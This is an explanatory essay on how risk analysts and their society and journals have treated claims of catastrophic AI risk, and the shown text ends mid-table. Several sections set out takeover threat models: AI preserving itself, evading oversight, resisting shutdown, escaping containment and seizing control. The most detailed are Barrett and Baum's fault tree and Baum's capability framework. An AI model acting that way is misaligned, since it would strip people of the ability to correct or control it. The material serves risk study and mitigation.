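# How professional risk analysts have received claims of catastrophic AI risk

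## What is professional risk analysis, and what was it asked to judge?

Professional risk analysis is the study of how activities and technologies can cause harm, how likely the harm is, and what people can do about it. The field developed in the second half of the twentieth century around nuclear power, spaceflight, chemicals and natural disasters. Serious accidents in all these areas may kill many people but are too rare for anyone to learn safety by trial and error. Risk analysts estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, judge whether the evidence for a new aircraft's safety is good enough to let it fly, and study why the public fears some dangers more than others.

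Since the 2010s, professional risk analysts have also had to assess a claim that came mostly from outside their field. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, argues that such systems could lead to an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI causes or enables harm on a global scale, up to human extinction.

### How the profession defines risk

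The best-known definition dates from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the subject to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? An analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that would follow, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

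R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. By that measure, a one-in-ten chance of one death equals a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths, because both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep probability and consequence separate. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to draw a curve that shows the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. They defined risk as the whole curve, and held that its average leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs.

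Critics of early reactor studies had complained that any list of accident scenarios is incomplete, since the most worrying scenario may be one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability to assign it, given that no such scenario had occurred in all the years of operation so far. This works tolerably well for an industry with many plant-years of operation, but when the record is short, the answer depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand.

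The Society for Risk Analysis (SRA), the main international professional society in the field, has never settled on one definition of risk. The textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a 1996 talk to the society in which Kaplan recalled that one of its first committees spent four years trying to define "risk" and then gave up. A later committee accepted seven definitions in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), which separates the idea of risk from the ways of measuring it. The simplest of the seven is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". Another defines risk as the uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something that humans value. None of the seven contains the word "probability", which the glossary introduces later as one tool for describing uncertainty.

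One of the glossary's ways of describing a risk has three parts: the consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them (usually a probability), and the background knowledge that supports both. The third part includes a judgement of how good that knowledge is, which risk analysts call strength of knowledge. If two analysts both put the chance of an accident at one in a thousand, but one relies on decades of records and the other on a chain of guesses, they have described different risks by this standard. Kaplan and Garrick had addressed the same problem within probability theory, by drawing a family of risk curves to show how sure the analyst was of each. Risk analysts have long disagreed about whether probability can express both the odds and the confidence in the odds, and the disagreement recurs in the arguments about AI.

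The glossary has not ended the dispute over the field's foundations. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020) wrote that the field still lacked consensus on its key scientific pillars, and called the situation "chaotic". Risk analysts are therefore likely to disagree when asked to judge a new danger.

### Chance, ignorance and base rates

Risk analysts distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatory) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, but nobody can know which will come up. If the die may be loaded, nobody knows the probabilities themselves. More throws will gradually reveal a loaded die, but they won't help anyone predict the next throw of a fair one.

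For most hazards, analysts naturally start with a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a defined class of comparable cases. They call that class the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a turbine trip, or sudden shutdown, at one particular power plant. The analyst knows something about the design in general, the plant's own history, and similar turbines elsewhere, and combines this evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

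Suppose, for example, that the experience of similar plants counts as two trips in ten years of running, and that this plant has run for five years without a trip. Its own record gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The similar plants alone give 0.2 trips a year. Pooling the two records gives two trips in fifteen years, or about 0.13 a year. The pooled rate depends on the earlier decision about which plants count as similar.

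Analysts often have no record to pool. Paté-Cornell lists the other sources for their numbers: data on similar parts elsewhere, tests, engineering or social-science models, and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, could draw on experience with US Navy submarine reactors. She regards experts as both essential and controversial, and would limit them where possible to the parts of a problem where they have real experience. If an accident has never happened, the analyst considers the smaller events that would have to occur together to produce it.

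Kaplan and Garrick went further, arguing that an analyst who is short of data has nothing but probability to use. They described statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling its absence. Their argument answers the common objection that probability is useless without enough data. Many risk analysts would agree with them about a pump failure, but fewer agree about an AI catastrophe.

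### Probabilistic risk assessment and a small fault tree

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts break an accident into events, give each a probability, and combine these into an overall risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, first developed PRAs of nuclear plants in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin with the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in the core. They identify initiating events that could cause it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which further failures would turn each event into an accident.

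Two kinds of diagram help with this. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. A fault tree runs backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Gates in the fault tree show how the failures combine. An AND gate passes a fault upwards only if all the events beneath it happen, while an OR gate passes it if any one of them happens.

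Take a storage tank at a chemical plant. It overflows if the inlet valve sticks open during filling *and* the protection against overfilling fails. The protection fails if the level sensor is dead *or* the operator misses the alarm. Suppose that on any one filling the valve sticks with probability 0.01, the sensor is dead with probability 0.02, and the operator misses the alarm with probability 0.05. If these failures are independent of one another, the calculation starts at the bottom of the tree, with the OR gate:

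P(protection fails) = 0.02 + 0.05 − (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.069

The subtraction takes out the fillings on which both things go wrong, which the addition would otherwise count twice. The AND gate then multiplies:

P(overflow) = 0.01 × 0.069 = 0.00069

That is about one filling in 1,450. The tree also shows that a stuck valve with a dead sensor contributes 0.0002 to the total and a stuck valve with a missed alarm contributes 0.0005, so a plant that can afford only one improvement should probably improve the alarm.

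The weak point is the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose the corrosion that jams the valve also tends to ruin the sensor, so that the sensor has failed half the time when the valve sticks. The protection then fails in those cases with probability 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.525, and the tank overflows on 0.525% of fillings, more than seven times as often as before, even though the valve and the sensor may each be as reliable as they were. This is why analysts spend much effort looking for shared causes of failure, such as floods, earthquakes or a common power supply.

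NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), which uses a tree of the same shape, sets out the method's limits plainly. A fault tree covers one chosen accident and only the causes the analyst considers realistic. It treats every event as either happening or not. The handbook's ground rules exclude unforeseen human actions, because the list of things a person might do is almost endless. NASA also advises engineers to treat a calculated probability of one in a billion or less as fictitious, because it generally means they have missed a more likely route to the accident.

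Estimates also become less certain as the analysis moves from the reactor to the effects of an accident outside the plant. The NRC considers estimates of core damage fairly precise, because engineers understand the protective systems well. Estimates of off-site deaths and economic losses are the least certain, because they depend on factors like wind speed and direction.

### Who the risk analysts are

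The Society for Risk Analysis (SRA) dates from 1980 and has published the journal *Risk Analysis* since 1981. It is small, with close to 1,000 members according to its *Exhibitor Prospectus & Sponsorship Opportunities* for 2026. Of these, 34% work at universities, 20% as consultants, 8% in government and 4% in industry; another 17% are retired or list no employment. Engineering and technology is the largest discipline, at 26%, followed by the social sciences at 21% and medicine and health at 18%. Natural scientists make up 5%. Computer science has no separate category, and none of the sixteen specialty groups in the prospectus, which range from microbial risk to security and defence, has AI in its name.

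The profession is much wider than the society. Many of the engineers who certify reactors, aircraft and safety-critical software work for regulators, manufacturers or independent assessors and may never attend an SRA meeting. Besides *Risk Analysis*, journals that publish research in the field include the *Journal of Risk Research*, *Safety Science*, and *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. *Core Subjects of Risk Analysis* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2020) includes risk perception, communication and governance in the field, along with risk assessment.

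Three strands of this profession have taken part in the debate about AI. One consists of quantitative analysts, who come from reliability engineering, decision analysis and statistics. They build models like the fault tree above, usually with far more branches, and want to know whether anyone can give a defensible numerical estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

System safety and assurance engineers ask whether a particular system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting, and what evidence would show that it is. An overall probability of human extinction is therefore of little use to them. They use hazard analyses such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control and feedback in a whole system. They also use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

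Scholars of risk perception and governance, many of them social scientists, study how people judge dangers, whom they trust, and who gets to decide which risks a society will take. They also see the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe as an event in public life, with advocates, audiences and effects on policy.

### The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse. AI could give a small group abilities that until now only states or rare specialists have had, above all in biological weapons and cyberattacks. This could happen even if the AI had no aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices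 develop biological weapons.

A second argument concerns loss of control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it to two premises. The first is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any goal. The second is that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and remove obstacles, including people. If developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, and the systems become capable enough, the result could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's outcomes. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the 2026 report links such scenarios to the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. According to the security association ASIS International, some experts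 consider these scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to matter. Some of the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years.

The third argument describes a gradual catastrophe that requires neither a malicious actor nor an AI takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, which weakens the obvious remedies. Eventually, people may be unable to influence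 what happens to them or even to secure basic needs. Kasirzadeh describes a related path, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's resilience until a shock causes irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Why the claim is awkward for this profession

An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so it has no base rate of its own, and any reference class will be open to dispute. Even before estimating probabilities, analysts must identify how a system may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical PRA assumes they can broadly do this in advance. This is more or less possible for reactors and aircraft, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, and its failures can be hard to recognise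 as failures. Gradual loss of human influence is even harder to fit into a fault tree, because the accident may not happen on any particular day.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also changes within months, whereas a reactor design stays in service for decades and analysts can keep refining one model of it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models released later in 2026 went far beyond that. A careful assessment may therefore describe a system that its developer has already replaced. Tests are an imperfect substitute for the missing history, because Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability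 could go unnoticed before release. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

The last difficulty is that people may be unable to learn from the worst accidents. Safety engineers learn from accidents and from the near misses that precede them. Paté-Cornell cites the 2010 BP blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several unheeded near misses. Smaller AI accidents may offer similar warnings if they resemble the large one. But survivors of an AI takeover might have no power to apply the lesson, and human extinction would leave no one to learn it. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than a turbine's five years without failure, because people can only observe a history in which humans survived, however high the risk was.

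## How did AI catastrophe enter the risk societies and their journals?

The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on human extinction in 2007, when few people outside the AI safety community worried about AI. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that events that could end humanity this century may be very improbable, but that preventing them could still have a high expected value because all future human lives depend on it. His worked example was an asteroid impact, which suited a risk journal because asteroids, unlike an AI catastrophe, have a base rate. Astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate roughly how often large objects hit the Earth.

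Few others were writing about such events. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, called recent attention to the subject "modest" and cited five works, including Matheny's. The book sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Baum began from the definition of risk as probability times magnitude, the shorthand that Kaplan and Garrick had criticised. Multiplying the two gives great weight to the largest events. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the future generations that Matheny included. An analyst who prefers to keep probability and consequence apart would first ask how the one-in-a-million estimate was reached.

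Baum soon helped to bring the subject into the SRA. At the society's 2010 annual meeting he met Tony Barrett, with whom he founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research organisation. GCRI's *Society for Risk Analysis Meetings* credits the SRA with "a central role" in the institute's existence. It also describes the society as "very welcoming" to people who study global catastrophes, beginning with its participation in a 2008 conference on the subject in Oxford, though it gives no details of what the SRA did there. GCRI has reason to be polite about the society because it regularly applies to speak at its meetings, but the record of those meetings gives the description some support.

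### GCRI's sessions at the SRA

An outside group can get onto the SRA's programme fairly easily if it has a definite subject. Under SRA's *Call for Abstracts and Submission Instructions* (2026), one person proposes a symposium topic and a list of speakers, and a programme committee decides whether to give them a session, usually of 90 minutes. GCRI organised such symposia for about a decade. Its list of SRA activities covers ten meetings between 2010 and 2021, with none in 2018 or 2020.

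AI catastrophe was one subject among many at these symposia. The talks listed for four of the meetings divide as follows, counting a talk as "mainly on AI" if its title or abstract makes AI the main subject:

| SRA meeting | GCRI symposia | Talks | Mainly on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2017 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Barrett and Baum gave the only AI talk in 2015. According to the abstract in GCRI's *SRA 2015 Annual Meeting*, they used fault trees and related diagrams to show how an extremely powerful AI might cause a global catastrophe and where people might intervene. They accepted that the scenarios were highly uncertain, but thought analysts could still make progress on them with established risk analysis methods. The other talks in their symposium covered climate change, geoengineering, nuclear war and the unintended consequences of human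 activity.

The 2016 meeting in San Diego brought the AI safety community and the society into direct contact. GCRI's *SRA 2016 Annual Meeting* lists a talk by Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. Critch argued that research on value alignment, or how to give AI systems goals that match human values, should be a top priority for reducing existential risk and could already begin. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist and GCRI affiliate, classified the ways a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arise. Barrett presented models for forecasting AI development.

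The remaining two talks were about nuclear war. In one, the decision analyst John Lathrop said that analysts have no way of knowing how often wars begin. He proposed using the profession's tools anyway, by building an approximate probabilistic model to find out which links between decisions and outcomes matter most. Critch also wanted to prevent a catastrophe that nobody could reliably quantify, but his abstract contains no model of the risk and no probabilities. It argues for a research programme and reports some progress on the technical problems.

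GCRI's presence at the SRA was greatest in 2017. That September, GCRI told its supporters that the society, which it called "competitive", had accepted three of its sessions, its most ever. But AI had almost disappeared from these sessions. The twelve talks in GCRI's *SRA 2017 Annual Meeting* cover subjects such as the nuclear balance, gene drives, and how to feed people if something blocked the sun. Vicki Bier, who would later co-edit the journal's special issue on AI, spoke about moving people away from flood-prone coasts.

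In 2019 AI catastrophe was the subject of a poster by Barrett. Its abstract, included in GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Session and Poster Presentation*, combines value alignment with cooperation between AI developers and ways to deter reckless ones. Baum's talk in the main session mentioned whether to launch advanced AI as an example of a hard decision, since doing so could cause a catastrophe or reduce other catastrophic risks, depending on the AI's design. The SRA's programme committee also added two speakers GCRI had not recruited, the legal scholar Arden Rowell and Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his research on how people perceive risk. The committee may simply have been filling slots, but it was willing to place prominent scholars in GCRI's session. By 2021 GCRI was involved in three presentations, all led by early-career researchers from its advising programme.

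AI appeared less in these sessions even though GCRI remained interested in it. In its plans for 2019, GCRI described AI as its largest focus, partly because many funders asked for it, and said its AI work would concentrate on practical questions of managing the risk. Baum and Barrett may have found more useful audiences for that work elsewhere.

### The journal's special issue on AI

*Risk Analysis* published a special issue on AI in April 2025 (volume 45, issue 4). The introduction, *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, describes 14 papers, 13 from that issue and one from an earlier issue. Roughly speaking, seven papers offer better tools for analysing familiar risks, six study risks from AI systems that people already use or soon might, and one is about AI takeover.

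Two of the papers on tools are typical of the group. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT how six consumer products might fail and what to do about it, then had product safety professionals judge its answers. ChatGPT did fairly well at brainstorming, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and sometimes outlandish. Madsen, Dillon and Morris found that recent near misses in a US Coast Guard database help to predict serious accidents on the same waterway. Other papers in the group covered rescue routes through flooded cities, leaks in tunnels, the repair of machines, and how well AI fits with older methods of analysing disasters. In the broadest paper, Stødle and colleagues reviewed the use of AI throughout risk analysis. They saw room for more AI but ruled out full automation, partly because of concerns about how AI represents uncertainty.

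Most of the papers on risks from AI concern a particular workplace or device. Macrae interviewed 40 people who develop, manage or regulate AI in healthcare. Winter and colleagues examined a swarm of ten robots designed to look after coats and bags in a public cloakroom, whose hazards range from collisions to mishandled belongings. Issa and colleagues surveyed 251 finance professionals about the stress of working with AI, and Faddi and colleagues tracked the reliability of an image-recognition system under attack. Paté-Cornell warned that an AI's recommendations may reflect an attitude to risk that the decision-maker does not share. Osman and El-Gendy studied the largest harms in this group. They simulated the effect of AI-driven cyberattacks on world trade and found significant falls in GDP.

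In the paper on takeover, Baum assessed whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cause one. His abstract describes the event as "something akin to taking over the world and killing everyone". Bier and her co-editors describe it more mildly in their introduction, as a "takeover of key decisions by generative AI" with potentially catastrophic consequences. They summarise Baum's method and then write, "We leave the answer to the paper." An editorial introduction is not the place to settle such a question, and they gave the paper as much space as most of the others, but readers who saw only the introduction could easily have thought it was about excessive reliance on automated decisions.

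The editors promised a second volume, and Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues (2026) introduced it in March. Three of the first thirteen articles in that month's *Risk Analysis* (volume 46, issue 3, 2026) are about AI. Wang and colleagues asked Chinese patients about the risks of medical AI and found that data quality and privacy concerned them most. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to extract causes and effects from reports of failures at American nuclear plants. Zhu and colleagues studied how attackers might exploit AI in carbon trading. All three articles deal with tools or everyday risks, the subjects that dominated the first volume.

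*Risk Analysis* has also published work on severe harm from AI outside the special issue. In December 2025 (volume 45, issue 12), Walsh presented two frameworks, one quantitative and one qualitative, for judging how AI changes the threat of deliberate biological attacks, and tried them out on invented scenarios. Walsh was addressing a question the US government had already asked, since a 2023 executive order had called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk.

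### The 2025 and 2026 meetings

The SRA's annual meeting covers more of the field than the journal can. The *2025 Annual Meeting Conference Program* (2025) lists 86 parallel sessions for the December meeting in Washington. Six (7%) have AI in the title, and ten have the word "climate".

The six AI sessions contain 29 talks. One session, on protecting infrastructure from extreme weather, is about AI as a tool. The other five cover both AI tools and ordinary concerns about AI, such as its adoption by insurers, its use in transport, and the errors it makes when summarising cyber threats. Some talks seem to have little to do with AI, such as one in the session on AI and the social sciences about how long new drugs stay on the American market.

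No session is about AI catastrophe, and no talk, poster or workshop has AI takeover or human extinction in its title. Speakers may of course have discussed either under a blander heading. Three talks come closest by their titles:

- Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, spoke on turning language models' benchmark scores into estimates of risk.
- Brandon Behlendorf of the University at Albany presented a new way to create tests of whether frontier AI could contribute to biological threats.
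- In a separate talk, Behlendorf discussed the difficulty of anticipating risks from language models, drawing on benchmarks and on "human uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI improves people's performance at a task.

These talks are about measuring dangerous abilities, chiefly those that people might misuse. Loss of control, which Critch had presented to the society nine years earlier, does not appear in any title. Paté-Cornell gave a talk on "alignment", but she used the word to refer to attitudes to risk in AI systems used for risk management. This was apparently the same concern as in her special-issue paper.

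The plenary sessions had similar priorities. At the opening session, speakers from the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction discussed systemic risks, using climate, infrastructure and finance as their examples. At the closing plenary, Robert Horton of Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport discussed, among other subjects, using AI to improve safety and anticipate disruptions. The agenda for a roundtable of younger risk professionals on the future of the field also included AI as one of several emerging issues that deserve researchers' attention.

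The SRA's 2026 meeting takes place in Atlanta from 6 to 10 December. The call for abstracts invited work on any topic in risk analysis, at scales from the individual to the global. It did not single out any hazard, so little can be inferred from the fact that it did not mention AI.

### Other societies and journals

Safety engineers outside the SRA also discuss AI at their meetings, mostly as something to use or work alongside. For its 2026 conference, the International Association for Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management scheduled sessions on AI and large language models and on how people and AI work together, on the same afternoon as sessions on wildfire and common-cause failures. The American Nuclear Society combined AI, machine learning and automation in one session at its June 2025 risk assessment meeting. These are only session titles, but they suggest that nuclear engineers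 come to AI through their own plants and methods.

*The Risks of Better Risk Radars* (2026), a talk given in Alicante at the annual conference of the SRA's European section, discusses using AI to detect emerging risks. It proposes that every risk model come with a description of its blind spots and known faults. For a financial risk manager, a catastrophe might be the collapse of a banking system. The journal *Risks* is accepting papers until the end of 2026 for a special issue, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, whose guest editor specialises in financial data science and systemic risk.

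### Why has there been so little coverage?

Matheny considered a similar question about extinction research in general. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH* quotes several of his guesses: extinction may seem impossible, inevitable, beyond anyone's control, or unimportant compared with other social problems, or the problems of method and philosophy may seem too hard to solve. All of these could apply to AI, but the record of the meetings and the journal better supports some more ordinary explanations.

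One possible reason is that the profession is divided into specialties that leave no natural place for AI, though this cannot explain very much. The SRA asks everyone who submits an abstract to choose up to three of its sixteen specialty groups, and students must choose a group to be considered for that group's award. None of the groups is for AI, so someone working on AI takeover would have to choose one such as Security and Defense or Decision Analysis and Risk. This may discourage a few people, but AI had six sessions in 2025 without a group of its own. Four of them were symposia, which individual researchers can propose on any subject.

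The boundaries between professions probably matter more than those within the society. A roundtable at the 2025 meeting discussed the gap between risk analysts and security specialists, whose fields developed separately. Its organisers noted that risk analysts emphasise uncertainty, likelihood and impact, while security specialists think about threats, vulnerabilities and intentions. If these two groups are still working out a common language, it is not surprising that risk analysts and the much younger AI safety community do not yet have one.

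Money has probably had some influence, though the evidence is indirect. A few sessions at the 2025 meeting dealt with the upheaval in the American government, which employs risk analysts and pays for their research. Bier was on the panel of one roundtable, called "Rebuilding a Risk Management and Risk Regulatory System out of the Ashes". Another dealt with cuts at the agencies responsible for health, food, drugs and the environment, and a National Science Foundation official spoke about the future of its funding for social research on risk. People whose usual work is under threat may have little time for a new subject. But nothing in the programme shows that anyone dropped a project on AI for lack of funds, and the shortage of coverage began long before the cuts.

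GCRI's funders were asking for work on AI by 2019, so money for the subject did exist. But they were supporting a specialist institute, and the SRA's connections are with other industries. The SRA's 2026 prospectus lists fourteen companies and trade associations among its members. They include chemical, oil, food and drug businesses, and the only computing company is Amazon Web Services.

Slow peer review accounts for some of the journal's difficulties. Baum's paper describes ChatGPT and GPT-4 as recent releases, but GPT-4 was two years old when the special issue came out. Articles often go online before they appear in an issue, so the true delay was shorter, but an assessment of current AI can become outdated in a few months. Slow review does not explain why AI catastrophe was missing from the 2025 meeting programme, since an abstract of at most 500 words submitted in May can lead to a talk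 in December.

The best-supported explanation is that very few people brought the subject to the society. Barrett and Baum organised or gave most of the early talks, and AI catastrophe became less visible as GCRI did less at the SRA. Neither is listed as a speaker for 2025. The SRA's rules also limit how much a few enthusiasts can present, because each person may give only one independent talk and one contribution to a symposium or roundtable. The programmes do not show how many proposals the committee rejected, so this explanation is incomplete too. But the committee accepted GCRI's proposals at meeting after meeting, which would be odd if it considered the subject illegitimate.

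The remaining possibility is that many risk analysts think an AI catastrophe too speculative to be worth their time. A conference programme cannot confirm this, because it would show the same gap if they were simply busy with other work. The SRA's members do discuss remote dangers. The 2025 meeting included a roundtable on space risks, with asteroid defence among its topics, and a talk on modelling the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Henry Willis of the research organisation RAND gave a five-minute talk on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which some biologists fear could evade immune systems. Nobody has made such an organism, so it has no accident record either.

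## What did risk analysts conclude when they assessed an AI catastrophe?

Risk analysts have published few full assessments of an AI catastrophe. Two of the best known come from GCRI, deal only with AI takeover, and give no probabilities. The earlier one describes the ways a takeover could happen. The later one lists the abilities an AI might need to take over and concludes that the models of 2024 mostly lacked them, though that conclusion is now out of date. A third assessment, written by RAND for the US government, covers AI alongside five other hazards.

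### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) worked out in full the kind of fault tree they had described to the SRA the year before. It models a scenario in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. A "takeoff" follows, a series of ever more intelligent AIs that ends in a superintelligence, which is significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

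That catastrophe is the top event of the tree. It happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. People are able to create a superintelligence by way of self-improving AI.
2. Some project builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains its decisive advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe, or never try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

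Removing any one condition prevents the catastrophe, but some conditions are beyond anyone's control. Whether superintelligence is possible, for example, is largely a fact about the world. Some researchers had suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own, while others answered that even the goal of playing chess well could lead it to hoard the world's resources. Bostrom thought that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. People can still influence whether the seed AI is built, whether it is contained and what goals it is given, and Barrett and Baum developed these branches further.

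A seed AI could be a digital copy of a whole human brain, which would require scanning the brain, digitizing the scan and running the result. It could also have a new design, such as a specialist in self-improvement that is below human level at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research. The 2026 evidence discussed below is most relevant to this specialist design. Every level of the branch also has an "other" box, much like the category Kaplan and Garrick added for scenarios nobody had thought of.

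Developers can contain an AI by limiting its takeoff or by restraining the superintelligence that results. People have time to intervene only if the takeoff is slow. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two measures combine. They write that containment fails if either measure fails, but then that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains the result. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because if the AI never takes off, there is no superintelligence to restrain.

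The analysts found the branch on goals the hardest to draw because researchers disagreed about what would make an AI's goals safe. Some wanted a mathematical proof of safety before anyone launched a seed AI. Others preferred to train the AI with rewards and punishments during its takeoff, a little as parents bring up a child. The analysts put all other approaches in a third group. An approach in any group could fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the engineers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure could come before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 separate ways to fail.

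Barrett and Baum also drew the branch another way, by listing measures that developers might build into a seed AI, such as safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. They did not know whether any one of these would be enough or whether developers would need them all, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose there are four such measures and each independently has a 50% chance of failing. If any one is enough, the AI is unsafe only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If developers need all four, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. An engineer who draws a fault tree for a reactor can usually find out which pump backs up which, but the structure of this tree was unknown, and it could matter more than any of the numbers.

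The branches also depend on one another. A fast takeoff defeats the limits on takeoff and also prevents training the AI as it grows, which Barrett and Baum point out needs a slow takeoff. A single cause can therefore disable two protections, as corrosion did in the storage tank. Multiplying the six probabilities as if they were independent would probably make the catastrophe look less likely than it is.

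### Interventions without probabilities

Barrett and Baum added five interventions to the tree, using arrows from influence diagrams, which decision analysts draw to show how a choice affects later events. Review boards could stop dangerous projects from building a seed AI, or require them to plan for containment. Barrett and Baum modeled these boards on the American review of biomedical research that others might misuse, and warned that the boards could miss secret projects and those in other countries. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff. Restrictions built into the AI, or other AIs acting as enforcers, could prevent an escape. Safety research could reduce the risk of any of the thirty failures, though not necessarily equally.

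Barrett and Baum left every probability in the tree blank because many of the values were highly uncertain, and estimating them properly would have taken much more research than one paper allowed. They still wrote that quantification should go ahead, with care. Their companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017), explained how an analyst might begin. Large parts of the tree have no data, so the numbers would have to come from experts, whose forecasts about AI had often been badly wrong. They proposed that specialists in superintelligence identify the steps a project must go through, and that specialists in technological forecasting estimate how long such steps usually take. They also recommended including intermediate steps in the model, so that errors in the experts' forecasts could be found before it was too late.

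A government can use the tree to see where it might act, but without numbers it cannot tell where to spend its money. Jackson and colleagues make the same complaint about the wider literature on AI catastrophe, which they find hard to use for ranking mitigations, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. The tree also leaves out misuse by people and any gradual loss of human influence that does not end with a superintelligence seizing control.

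Barrett and Baum nevertheless concluded that an AI catastrophe is not fundamentally different from other technological catastrophes, because it too arises from combinations of events involving people and the things they build. Their fault tree partly supports this by showing that risk analysts can lay out the argument for AI takeover in their usual form and identify the steps people disagree about, though it doesn't show that doing so will give a useful estimate.

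### Baum's seven characteristics

By the time Baum returned to the subject, ChatGPT and its rivals had given him real systems to examine. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, the paper in the *Risk Analysis* special issue, compared the characteristics an AI might need for a takeover with those that language models had already shown. He considered both a rapid takeover by one system and a gradual one, in which people hand over so much of the economy to AI that they can no longer take it back. He put the risk in a formula:

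R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. P_T is the probability that the AI would be able to take over, which depends on six capabilities, C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that an AI with this ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals, C7. Baum adapted the six capabilities from a list Bostrom published in 2014.

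| Characteristic | Meaning | Baum's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
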